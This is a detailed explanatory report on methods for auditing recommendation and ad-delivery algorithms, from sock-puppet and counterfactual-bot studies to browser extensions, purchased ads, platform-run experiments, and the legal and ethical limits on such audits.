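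The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, and ads change from hour to hour. So they ran 100 blocks of ten and compared each browser only with others in its block. The permutation test likewise reshuffled labels only within blocks.

They gave the ads from 900 browsers to a machine-learning program, which looked for patterns that distinguished browsers set to male from those set to female, instead of deciding in advance which ads to count. Then they used the program to predict the gender setting of the remaining 100 browsers from their ads alone. It was right 93% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Because the search and the test used different browsers, the researchers could look for any pattern in the first set and still test only one hypothesis in the second. The p-value was below 0.00005, even after they corrected for the five gender experiments they ran.

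In the two ads that best identified a male browser, a career coaching service promised executive jobs paying "$200k+". Google showed these ads 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. A few unusual browsers don't explain the gap, since the more common ad reached 402 male browsers and 60 female ones.

This was the only one of the five experiments with a significant result. Browsers that did not visit the employment sites showed no difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July 2014, two months after the original, the program was correct only 55% of the time. The coaching ads appeared 48 times, down from 2,170.

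All 48 showings of the coaching ads went to browsers set to male, though. Datta and colleagues considered 48 too few to establish anything, but a test of the coaching ads alone would have been more sensitive than an analysis of every ad. The coaching ads reached 15 browsers in July, all set to male. If the gender setting made no difference, the chance that all 15 would be male is less than one in 30,000. Testing these ads on the July data is fair because they had already stood out in May, so the choice doesn't depend on the July results.

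Other results from the same study were easier to repeat. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received more than 3,300 ads for one rehabilitation centre, and the control group received none. Nothing on the Ad Settings page showed that Google had registered the visits. Three variations on the experiment, including one on another newspaper's site, had the same outcome.

Unlike Sweeney, the researchers assigned the trait at random, so the gender setting caused the difference in ads. But that difference could have arisen through Google, the coaching service or other advertisers. The service may have requested a male audience, or targeted a characteristic more common among men. Google's software may have shown the ad to more men because men clicked on it more often. Other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, leaving less space for the service's ad.

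Datta and colleagues say they can't tell these explanations apart and can't assign blame. They don't claim that anyone broke a law, and Google's policies allowed it to vary ads by gender. They still call the result discrimination, arguing that encouraging men more than women to seek highly paid work could widen the pay gap whatever the mechanism. That is a reasonable position about the harm, but a regulator deciding whom to hold responsible would need records that only Google and the advertiser have.

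### Replaying real YouTube histories

Showing that a system responds to its users is easier than showing that it changes what they do. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who goes to Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. By counting such clicks, analysts had credited recommendations with roughly 10–30% of a site's activity. But the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. The effect of the recommendation is the difference between what the shopper did and what they would have done without it, and nobody can observe both.

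Claims that YouTube radicalizes its viewers have the same difficulty. Haroon and colleagues' sock puppets followed YouTube's recommendations, and a growing share of the channels they encountered were problematic. A person with the same history who ignored the recommendations might have watched something worse.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023; published in a journal in 2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply the missing comparison. They chose 125 sequences of 120 videos that members of a panel of 87,988 Americans had watched, using browsing records from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these sequences, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from the much rarer people who watched a lot of far-right material.

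For each sequence, four bots with their own Google accounts watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. Then they separated. One bot carried on with the person's next 60 videos. Another always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each video's partisanship by its channel and calculated:

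preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the recommended path

A positive number means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied. Because the bots had identical histories, neither the person's past nor YouTube's record of it can explain the gap. The design isolates the effect of following YouTube's recommendations for the next 60 videos.

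On average, the recommended paths were less partisan. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right material a person watched. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. The researchers had sorted people by their first 60 videos only. Choosing people for an extreme second half would have built the result into the sample.

In another experiment, bots watched the videos in a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after roughly 30 centrist ones. The homepage still showed a few after 90, and it took even longer to adjust when the far-right history was longer.

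Some of the limits are practical. To fit months of viewing into two or three days, the bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, and never for more than ten minutes. The histories came only from desktop computers, and the bots replayed them in early 2023, after the original viewing period. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to the years after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce the viewing of harmful material. Researchers can no longer run the test on the older version, which prompted the original alarm.

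The main result depends on a larger assumption, that a person's recorded path represents the person's own preferences. YouTube was recommending videos to these people as they watched, and presumably suggested some of the videos in their histories. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a viewer who always clicks on one of the three will watch far-right videos ten times as often as a bot that chooses at random. The calculation attributes the whole difference to the viewer's preference, although the viewer might never have found those videos without the sidebar. Any influence that YouTube had on the person's tastes in earlier years also counts as preference.

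The bots that only followed recommendations moved toward the centre, so the experiment is good evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes passive viewers toward extremes. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that what people watch mostly reflects what they want. The experiment on switching histories doesn't need the assumption, because it measures only how recommendations respond to viewing. Researchers would have to change real people's recommendations to find out what heavy viewers would watch if the sidebar offered them something else.

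## Audits with real users, advertising tools and platform data

Auditors can use bots that replay a person's viewing history to record what YouTube recommends, but not to measure whether the recommendations change people's opinions. To gather evidence about people, auditors can recruit volunteers, buy advertisements and see who receives them, or rely on experiments that a platform runs on its own users.

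### Google results on people's own computers

In a crowdsourced audit, researchers hire testers to carry out set tasks. For example, 200 Americans let Hannák and colleagues run searches in their browsers. Volunteers can also install a browser extension that copies what a website shows them, or donate data they already have, such as a viewing history downloaded from a platform. Donated records can cover months or years of ordinary behaviour, but donors looked for different things at different times, so differences between their records have many possible causes.

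A browser extension can supply the missing control. For *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages* (2018), Robertson, Lazer and Wilson recruited 187 Americans in the weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. The participants answered a survey and installed a Chrome extension, which ran the same search at the same time in a standard window and a private ("incognito") window and saved both results pages. In the standard window, Google could read the person's cookies and recognize their account if they were logged in. The private window, which served as the control, withheld the cookies.

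The researchers chose 21 search terms, such as "Trump", "Republican" and "China", and the extension added the four suggestions that Google offered for each, making 105 queries. Not everyone completed all the queries, but the study collected 15,337 pairs of pages, or about 82 per person. To score each pair, the researchers subtracted its rank-biased overlap from 1, so two identical lists of results score 0. They set the weights so that the first 13 results counted for about 80% of the score, because those results attract about 80% of clicks.

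Both windows ran at the same time on one computer, so they shared a location. The score therefore measures the effect of cookies but not personalization by location, which was a major cause of differences in the earlier audit by Hannák and colleagues.

Robertson and colleagues found relatively little personalization. The scores were 19.3% higher, in relative terms, for people logged in to a Google account than for people who were not. Scores did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans over the whole period.

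The comparison between windows is a controlled experiment, but the comparison between logged-in and logged-out people is not, because participants arrived already logged in or logged out. Those who stay logged in may also use Google more. The data give some reason to suspect this, since the difference between logged-in and logged-out people was not significant among regular users of Google Docs, Drive or Maps.

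The significance tests also overstate the evidence. With 187 people, the researchers' rank test cannot produce a statistic above about 8,700, but they report one of 15.2 million for the login comparison. They must have treated every pair of pages as independent, although one person's searches all share the same cookies and account. This is the same error as counting ads instead of browsers. The login result is still plausible, since Hannák and colleagues also found an effect of being logged in. The finding that people with very mild opinions of Trump received the most personalization is odder, and may be due to a few participants.

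The extension did not open a second private window, so the study has no measure of baseline noise. Some of the small difference between the windows would have appeared even without cookies. This matters most for the finding that personalization was 37.6% higher on the day after the inauguration than four weeks later. Google's results change quickly when news is breaking, and that alone may make two windows differ more. The researchers also recruited different people each week.

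*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) drew on 187 participants recruited after the same inauguration, so the two papers should not count as independent samples. A study that Robertson and colleagues released in December 2021 found that people's engagement with partisan and unreliable news outweighed their exposure to it in Google's results, according to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans asymmetrically select into echo chambers when searching Google, researchers conclude*. The evidence on political tailoring is mixed, however. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict, cites newer studies which suggest that a user's politics can influence the results, especially the top news listings.

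### Who volunteers, and what they reveal

Tech Policy Press points out that the 2021 study had only hundreds of participants, a tiny fraction of Google's users. A random sample of that size would be enough for many purposes. The bigger problem is self-selection, because people who agree to install a program that monitors their searches may differ from those who refuse.

In the 2017 sample, the average age was 32 and 22% had a positive opinion of Trump, whose approval rating averaged 42% at the time. An unusual sample does not invalidate the comparison between two windows on one person's computer, but it makes the average result a poor estimate for Americans in general. Researchers cannot correct for differences the survey did not ask about.

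Privacy also limits what other researchers can check. A page of search results may reveal where someone lives or what worries them. Robertson and colleagues published their code and summary data but withheld the raw results to protect the participants. Extensions that record a volunteer's social media feed also collect posts by other people, who haven't agreed to take part.

### Audits that users start themselves

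Hired testers and volunteers follow a researcher's plan. *Everyday algorithm auditing*, by Shen, DeVos and colleagues, examines cases in which ordinary users noticed something wrong and investigated it together.

One case began when a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague. Zoom's software had failed to recognize the colleague's face and erased him from a video call. Twitter then automatically cropped the picture to show only Madland. When he posted about that too, other users tested the cropping program with their own pictures and shared evidence for and against a racial pattern. Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it.

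In another case, small business owners investigated whether Yelp's filtering of reviews hurt businesses that did not buy its advertising. Shen and colleagues divide such audits into four phases: someone notices a problem, others hear about it, the group forms and tests explanations, and ideally somebody fixes the problem. Many audits stop before the last phase.

Users can find faults that professionals would not think to look for. One company's team spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release, from users, that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Paid testers are less likely to catch such faults because they work through assigned tasks and may not resemble the people who use the system.

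These audits are much worse at measuring how common a fault is. People share the crops that shock them and have little reason to post the ordinary ones, so a thousand bad examples could come from ten thousand tests or from ten million. Two faces in a photograph also differ in lighting, size and position, which makes it hard to attribute a crop to skin colour. A group could address both problems by agreeing on a set of pictures in advance and reporting every result, but this would be close to a scraping audit. Sweeney's study of arrest ads used this approach.

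### Reordering feeds in the browser

An extension can also change what people see, which lets researchers test a ranking that no platform offers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, did this on X with 1,256 people. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. *Science* published the study in November 2025.

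Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that a platform sent and passed them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before participants saw them. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and moved down insults and outrage. Another inserted items from 95 news sources.

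In a pooled analysis planned in advance, the five alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100, as people felt slightly warmer toward the other side and slightly cooler toward their own. The alternatives reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. They also lowered scores on an index of people's experiences on the platforms, mainly because of the ranking that added news and one that showed politically surprising posts.

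Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 2.1 degrees measures only a change in feelings toward the other party, while the 1.5 points also includes people cooling toward their own.

The evidence for the effect on polarization is moderate. The study reports the p-value only as below 0.05, and the result might not remain significant after correcting for the study's ten main outcomes. But all five alternatives moved polarization in the same direction, and the earlier experiment's result was in that direction too.

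Participation was another weakness. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the researchers analysed the 55% who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. They received only 3,739 responses to the final survey. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so the comparison is probably fair for those who stayed. But 62% of them were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on phones.

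Metaxa and colleagues would probably not call this an algorithm audit, because it measures what happens to users. But it shows whether a different ranking would have affected them, which a recording of a feed cannot do.

### Buying ads to see who receives them

An auditor can buy advertisements on a platform, which delivers them and reports who saw them, as it does for any customer. This method requires no volunteers, fake accounts or scraper. Reviewers call it platform repurposing, or a carrier puppet audit, because the test affects real users.

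Advertisers choose a target audience, but the platform decides which members of it see the ad. Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an ad. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Facebook also considers how likely people are to respond to each ad and how relevant it expects the ad to be to the user. Two ads with the same target audience and budget can therefore reach very different people.

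In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads to measure how much the audience reached varied from ad to ad. Some of the variation came from competition between advertisers. When they ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the ads with the lowest budgets reached audiences that were over 55% men and those with the highest budgets under 45%, probably because other advertisers bid more for women. In later experiments, they gave all the ads the same budget, ran them at the same time and targeted the same audience, so that this competition affected every ad equally.

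The ads' content made a large difference to who saw them. An ad about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, and one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women. Most of this difference came from the picture. Facebook might have learned from clicks who liked each picture, so the researchers made pictures that were 98% transparent. People saw blank white squares, but software could still read the image data. In a test open to all adult Facebook users in the United States, the audience for the invisible "male" pictures was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for the invisible "female" ones.

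Users couldn't have responded to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images itself. Sweeney had no comparable way to trace the arrest ads she studied to the platform. The test doesn't rule out the influence of clicks, since Facebook may have trained its predictions on how people responded to earlier ads.

The researchers then advertised 11 kinds of job, with five different pictures for each, and asked Facebook for the same audience every time. The audience for the lumber job ads was 90% men, and the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% women. In the most extreme cases, 72% of the people who saw the lumber ads were white and 75% of those who saw the taxi driver ads were Black.

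Facebook reports the sex of an ad's audience but not its race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include each voter's race, to upload a list of white voters from one part of the state and Black voters from another. Facebook's report on where people saw each ad then indicated their race. About 10% of the ads went to people outside the chosen areas, whose race the researchers couldn't infer.

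This method can make a regional difference look racial, for example if people around Raleigh happen to be more interested in lumber work than people around Charlotte. For a set of housing ads, the researchers controlled for this by running each ad twice and swapping which race came from which area. The audience was still over 72% Black for some housing ads and only 51% Black for others. They did not do this for the job ads, so the racial figures for jobs are less reliable than the figures for men and women.

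### Jobs with the same requirements

A platform could defend such results by arguing that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. American law allows employers to consider genuine job requirements, although it is unclear how far the law on job advertising applies to platforms. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to detect skew in ad delivery that differences in qualifications would not explain.

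The researchers advertised pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service, both need delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If the men in an audience are better qualified to drive, they are better qualified for both jobs. A platform that considers only qualifications should therefore show the two ads to about the same proportion of women, even if that proportion is not half.

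The researchers ran each pair at the same time on Facebook and on LinkedIn in February 2021, with a budget of $50 per ad, and repeated the test on three audiences. LinkedIn does not report sex, so they used the voter records again, taking men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. To decide whether a gap was larger than chance would produce, they calculated:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

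Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in the two ads' audiences, s is the share in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the ads appeared. A Z above 1.96 counts as significant. Suppose women make up 55% of one audience and 50% of the other. If each ad appeared 1,000 times, Z is 2.24 and the gap is significant. If each appeared 340 times, close to the smallest number in the study, Z falls to 1.31 and the gap is no longer significant.

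On Facebook, the Domino's ad went to a significantly higher proportion of men than the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, there was no significant difference. Imana and colleagues also tested ads for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a jeweller and a car dealer. From the whole study, they conclude that Facebook's delivery was skewed by sex in a way that qualifications can't justify, and that they failed to find such a skew on LinkedIn.

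The Facebook result is strong evidence against the qualifications defence, but only if the jobs are as similar as they look, and Instacart's workers, for example, also pick groceries off the shelves. The formula assumes that every appearance of an ad is independent, which is doubtful if the same person sees it several times, and only the platform could check. The LinkedIn test could have missed a small gap. It would also have assigned the wrong sex to anyone who had moved between the two halves of the state, which would make a real gap look smaller.

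It is harder to establish who is responsible for skewed ad delivery than to show that it occurs. In their main tests, both teams chose clicks or job applications as the goal of their ads, as an ordinary employer might, so Facebook could argue that it had delivered the ads as the advertiser requested. Imana and colleagues take no position on the legal question, but they suggest that platforms may have to stop offering such goals for job ads if they cause discrimination.

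Before the 2021 study, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch had replicated the 2019 findings with European audiences, according to Imana and colleagues. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing ads and agreed to change how it delivers them. It later extended the change to ads for jobs and credit, so the figures from 2019 and 2021 are not a reliable description of Facebook today. However, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann reported in 2024 that Meta's delivery of ads for colleges was skewed by race.

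None of the people who saw these ads had agreed to take part in research. Both teams linked their ads to real jobs or websites, and Ali and colleagues used topics such as music and bodybuilding for most of their tests. Still, women were less likely than men to see the lumber ads, so by buying them the auditors contributed to the unequal treatment they were measuring.

The harm to any one person was slight, because the jobs were already listed publicly and the ads were a tiny fraction of what Facebook shows. Résumé tests arguably do more harm, since employers spend time on applicants who don't exist. The evidence was also hard to get otherwise. When the US housing department sued Facebook over discrimination, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that its ad delivery systems played a part. That seems a good enough reason to run genuine ads without consent, though not false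 or harmful ones.

### Experiments run by the platform

A platform can randomly assign its users to different algorithms without recruiting anyone. Twitter did this in 2016, when it introduced an algorithmic timeline and kept a random group of users on the old chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, analysed the experiment in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, published in 2022. The control group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

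The researchers compared how far politicians' tweets reached among users with chronological timelines and users with algorithmic ones. If a party's tweets reached 2% of the first group and 3% of the second, the algorithm amplified the party by 50%. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The researchers found no evidence that it favoured the far left or far right over moderate parties.

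Outsiders cannot match this design. Its users did not volunteer, so self-selection is not a problem, and the random assignment shows that the algorithm caused the difference in reach. The experiment does not explain why the algorithm had that effect. Right-wing politicians may have written tweets that attracted more replies, for instance. People in the control group also followed accounts whose owners used the algorithmic timeline, so the comparison misses any influence the algorithm had on what those owners posted. The browser experiments have the same gap, since they changed the feeds of only a few thousand readers.

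Morosini and colleagues consider platform-run experiments the strongest way to identify causes, but rare and dependent on the platform's discretion. The research is not independent, because the company decides what to test and what to publish. Twitter published a result that invited criticism, so it probably did not design the study to flatter itself, but readers can't repeat the experiment or know which others the company withheld. The closest outside check is the study of X in November 2024 by Morosini and colleagues, whose simulated users also saw more right-leaning posts in the algorithmic feed. By then the company had a new owner and the algorithm had changed, so the agreement is suggestive at best.

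Academics can sometimes work with a company while keeping some of their independence. In a series of experiments with Meta, researchers gave people chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes affected polarization. They add that many algorithms that platforms don't currently offer remain untested. This is the main argument for also running such experiments in the browser, even with a smaller and less typical group of people.

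### What each design can and cannot show

The best method depends on whether the auditor wants to discover a fault, measure it or learn how it affects people. Users' complaints are a good source of hypotheses, and buying ads is a cheap way to test hypotheses about ad delivery. The company's experiments are the only good way to measure the average effect of a platform's own algorithm on all its users.

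| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Extension that records results | What volunteers receive, and how it differs from a control on the same computer | The average for all users, or which of a person's traits caused a difference |
| Donated data | What people saw over a long period of normal use | Causes, unless there is a suitable comparison group |
| User-started audit | That a fault exists, including one that experts overlooked | How common the fault is |
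| Extension that changes feeds | How another ranking affects volunteers' attitudes and habits | What would happen if everyone's feed changed |
| Matched ads | Whether a platform sends different ads to different groups when targeting and budget are equal | The exact rule behind the skew, or who is legally responsible |
| Platform-run experiment | The average effect of an algorithm on a random sample of users | Anything the company chooses not to test or publish |

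## Platform access, law and repeat audits

Outside audits usually take place without the company's agreement, and the company can often stop them. It writes the rules for using its site, decides what data to offer researchers and can close any account it suspects. It can also change the system soon after an audit, which makes the result hard to check.

### Terms of service and blocked accounts

A website's terms of service often forbid automated downloading, even of public pages. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues reported that some scholarly associations expected internet researchers to obey these terms without exception, so a researcher who broke them might be unable to publish even a sound audit.

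For some years, researchers could often avoid scraping by using platforms' free programming interfaces. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter ended its free interface for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Access now varies by platform. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), Bluesky has an open interface, TikTok makes researchers apply, and X charges for data unless European law requires free access.

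These closures hurt algorithm auditing less than other research on social media. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, point out that data from an interface can describe the content on a platform but not how its recommender behaves. To study the recommender, an auditor has to see a feed, which usually requires an account.

Platforms are getting better at blocking the simulated users that auditors create. X's sign-up checks stopped about a quarter of the accounts that Morosini and colleagues had planned. In Italy, TikTok banned simulated users so quickly that Mosnar and colleagues could not run their audit there. They suspect that their proxy servers, which make a program appear to be in another country, led to the bans, because some were not in the country the provider had indicated. Platforms have good reason to block bots, since propagandists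 use them too and a researcher's bot looks much the same to the platform.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Early on, researchers in the United States feared that auditing a platform could send them to prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. If a website's terms of service define what access is authorized, breaking them might be a crime.

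Sandvig and colleagues cited the case of Andrew Auernheimer, whom a court had sentenced to three and a half years in prison for sending ordinary web requests to AT&T's public site. An appeals court had vacated his conviction a month before they presented their paper, because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. A lawyer had advised one of the four researchers that scraping was almost certainly illegal. They found it absurd that a person could legally be paid to act like a program when a program could not legally act as a user, but they concluded that this was the law.

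In 2016, Sandvig and his co-author Karrie Karahalios challenged the law by suing the US government, together with Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University. Mislove and Wilson wanted to create false accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination. The researchers argued that punishing such work would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

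In March 2020, a federal district court in Washington, D.C. ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a public website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge reasoned that otherwise every website owner could decide what counts as a crime. Since the plaintiffs' planned research was not a crime, he dismissed the case as moot and did not decide the constitutional question.

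The ruling does not bind other courts. It concerns only criminal law, so a company can still close an auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, but left open whether a contract or policy alone can make access unauthorized. Prosecution for an ordinary audit now looks unlikely in the United States, and a lawsuit or a ban is a more realistic risk.

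### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union instead requires the largest companies to share data. The Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. According to Peers (2026, *Digital Services Act*), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

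Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to access data. Both are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, minors or fundamental rights.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public | Non-public, such as records of how a platform profiles its users |
| Who may apply | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Vetted researchers at academic institutions, inside or outside the EU |
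| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's EU home country, usually Ireland |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| State in late 2026 | Platforms delay or refuse many requests | No approvals by mid-September |

The last entry comes from *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an audience member's account of a keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. It is not an official count, and regulators may have approved requests since. Weller also said that applicants for non-public data must be free from commercial interests, have a data management plan, a data protection assessment and certified security standards, and submit a separate application for each platform. Regulators may send questions back over several rounds before they consider approval.

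For auditors, the most valuable non-public data may be the results of companies' own A/B tests, which researchers asked for when the EU was drafting the rules. With those results, outsiders could study experiments like Twitter's without waiting for the company to publish. But applicants have to describe data they have never seen. The Act's rules require platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) argues that researchers who have been refused broad access by a platform may not know enough to make the precise request the law demands.

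The route to public data has been open longer. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months, and the data they receive differ from what ordinary users see. The application process also favours researchers who already have funding. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which funders expect applicants to have data already, but researchers without funding lack the time and legal help to get it.

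In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). Researchers can get some data without applying for access. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) points to the advertising archives that large platforms must keep and to a public database of decisions to remove or restrict content.

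It is unclear whether the Act also protects sock puppets. Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) permits researchers to break terms of service when they study systemic risks. This is plausible for collecting public pages but harder to defend for false accounts, because the article requires platforms to provide access to public data and does not mention such accounts. Companies and researchers also still dispute what "public" covers. EU copyright law has a separate exception for research, and *PETLP* (2025) concludes that a blanket ban on automated access by researchers would probably go further than that law allows. That conclusion is about copying material and does not address false accounts.

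### The early predictions

In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues favoured crowdsourcing and doubted that sock puppet audits would be workable in many important situations. Two years later Mittelstadt thought no audit was feasible unless platforms cooperated or were compelled to. Automated collection still became the usual method.

The legal danger was smaller than it first appeared. Computer scientists already commonly scraped websites despite the law in 2014, and they continued to do so. Automated agents were also practical, because a researcher can run thousands of them without recruiting or paying anyone.

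Crowdsourcing also proved risky. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political ads through a browser extension that volunteers had installed.

Mittelstadt cited the 2014 paper in support of his prediction, although its main recommendation was a design that needed no cooperation. He was more accurate about how systems work internally, which outsiders still struggle to establish. Article 40(4) is the kind of compulsion he had in mind, but it has been slow to produce results. The published record may also make auditing look easier than it is, because it leaves out audits that researchers abandoned on legal advice or after a ban.

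### Deception and false data

A sock puppet audit deceives the company and puts false data into a system that other people use. Résumé tests also deceive people, including honest employers. Sandvig and colleagues explain that scholars accept this deception because the Belmont Report, the basis of research ethics in the United States, calls for weighing risks against benefits, and evidence of discrimination is a large benefit.

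The same reasoning rules out deception for trivial purposes. In 2001, a Columbia University business professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants, falsely claiming that their food had poisoned him. His dean called the study "an egregious error in judgment", and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

Most software audits are easy to justify by this standard, since they place almost no burden on the platform. Sandvig and colleagues therefore wanted scholarly associations to weigh terms of service against the public interest too, instead of treating them as binding. That seems right, since otherwise a company could block research on its platform by adding a clause to its terms.

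The effects of audits on other users deserve more attention, because a simulated user's likes and viewing time may influence what a platform recommends to real people. Mosnar and colleagues used a small number of bots, concentrated on popular videos, where an extra like hardly matters, and afterwards reversed every action they could, but they couldn't undo the views. About a quarter of the videos their bots encountered were ads, so their 42 planned accounts, at up to 1,000 videos each, could have watched about 10,000 ads meant for people. The harm is tiny, but it would grow with the number of bots. Sandvig and colleagues asked how much false data an auditor needs to detect a bias, and how much would disturb the system being tested. They had no answer, though they expected large platforms to absorb the data easily.

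Studying real people avoids deceiving the platform but intrudes on users' privacy. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) built a browser tool called Robin to monitor what consenting users saw, and had to list the kinds of website it could record. Deceiving a large company is arguably less harmful than collecting people's searches about their health.

Auditors shouldn't be the only judges of whether their own question is important enough. Mosnar and colleagues work at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia. An ethics committee there approved the institute's auditing project in December 2024, and ethical oversight continued until the project ended, according to KInIT's *AI Auditology D.1.2 Final report* (2026). The committee was internal, so this was a limited check.

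### Rerunning the TikTok audits

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat two audits of TikTok's For You feed. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) used simulated users to compare how location, watching, liking and following affect recommendations. Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) combined simulated users with viewing records from real ones to estimate how much of the feed TikTok personalizes.

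The new audit took place in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the first one. The researchers ran 17 scenarios, four of them twice. In each scenario, a treated account and a control account used TikTok's website at the same time, scrolling through 250 videos in each of four sessions about a day apart. The treated account differed in one respect, such as liking every video with a hashtag from a list that included "cooking" and "minecraft". The work took about nine person-months.

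| | Earlier audits | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest influence on the feed | Following a creator | Watching a video for longer |
| Effect of longer watching | Little gain beyond 75% of the video | Slight gain at 200%, strong at 400% |
| Average similarity of identical users' feeds | 35% | 10% |
| Share of videos matching the user's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

The first row suggests that TikTok now learns more from what people watch than from whom they follow, but the evidence is weak. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags in each pair's feeds at the beginning and end of the run. The similarity between the two feeds fell by one or two percentage points when the treated account watched some videos for longer, but not when the account liked videos or followed creators. Most scenarios had only one pair of accounts, and a permutation test on one pair cannot give a p-value below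 0.5.

Liking and following had a stronger effect than longer viewing when personalization was measured instead by the drop in video popularity. Feeds tend to move toward less popular videos as a platform learns a user's tastes, so a larger drop suggests more personalization. When the treated accounts liked videos or followed creators at random, popularity fell by 67%, against 18% for the controls. When they watched random videos for longer, it fell by 2%, against 38% for the controls. Mosnar and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure can reverse a finding.

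The researchers also found that TikTok may never have registered their bots' likes and follows. They requested the bots' records under European data protection law, which lets people obtain the data a company holds about them. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected. Following may therefore seem to have a weak effect in 2025 only because TikTok's website did not pass follows on to the recommender.

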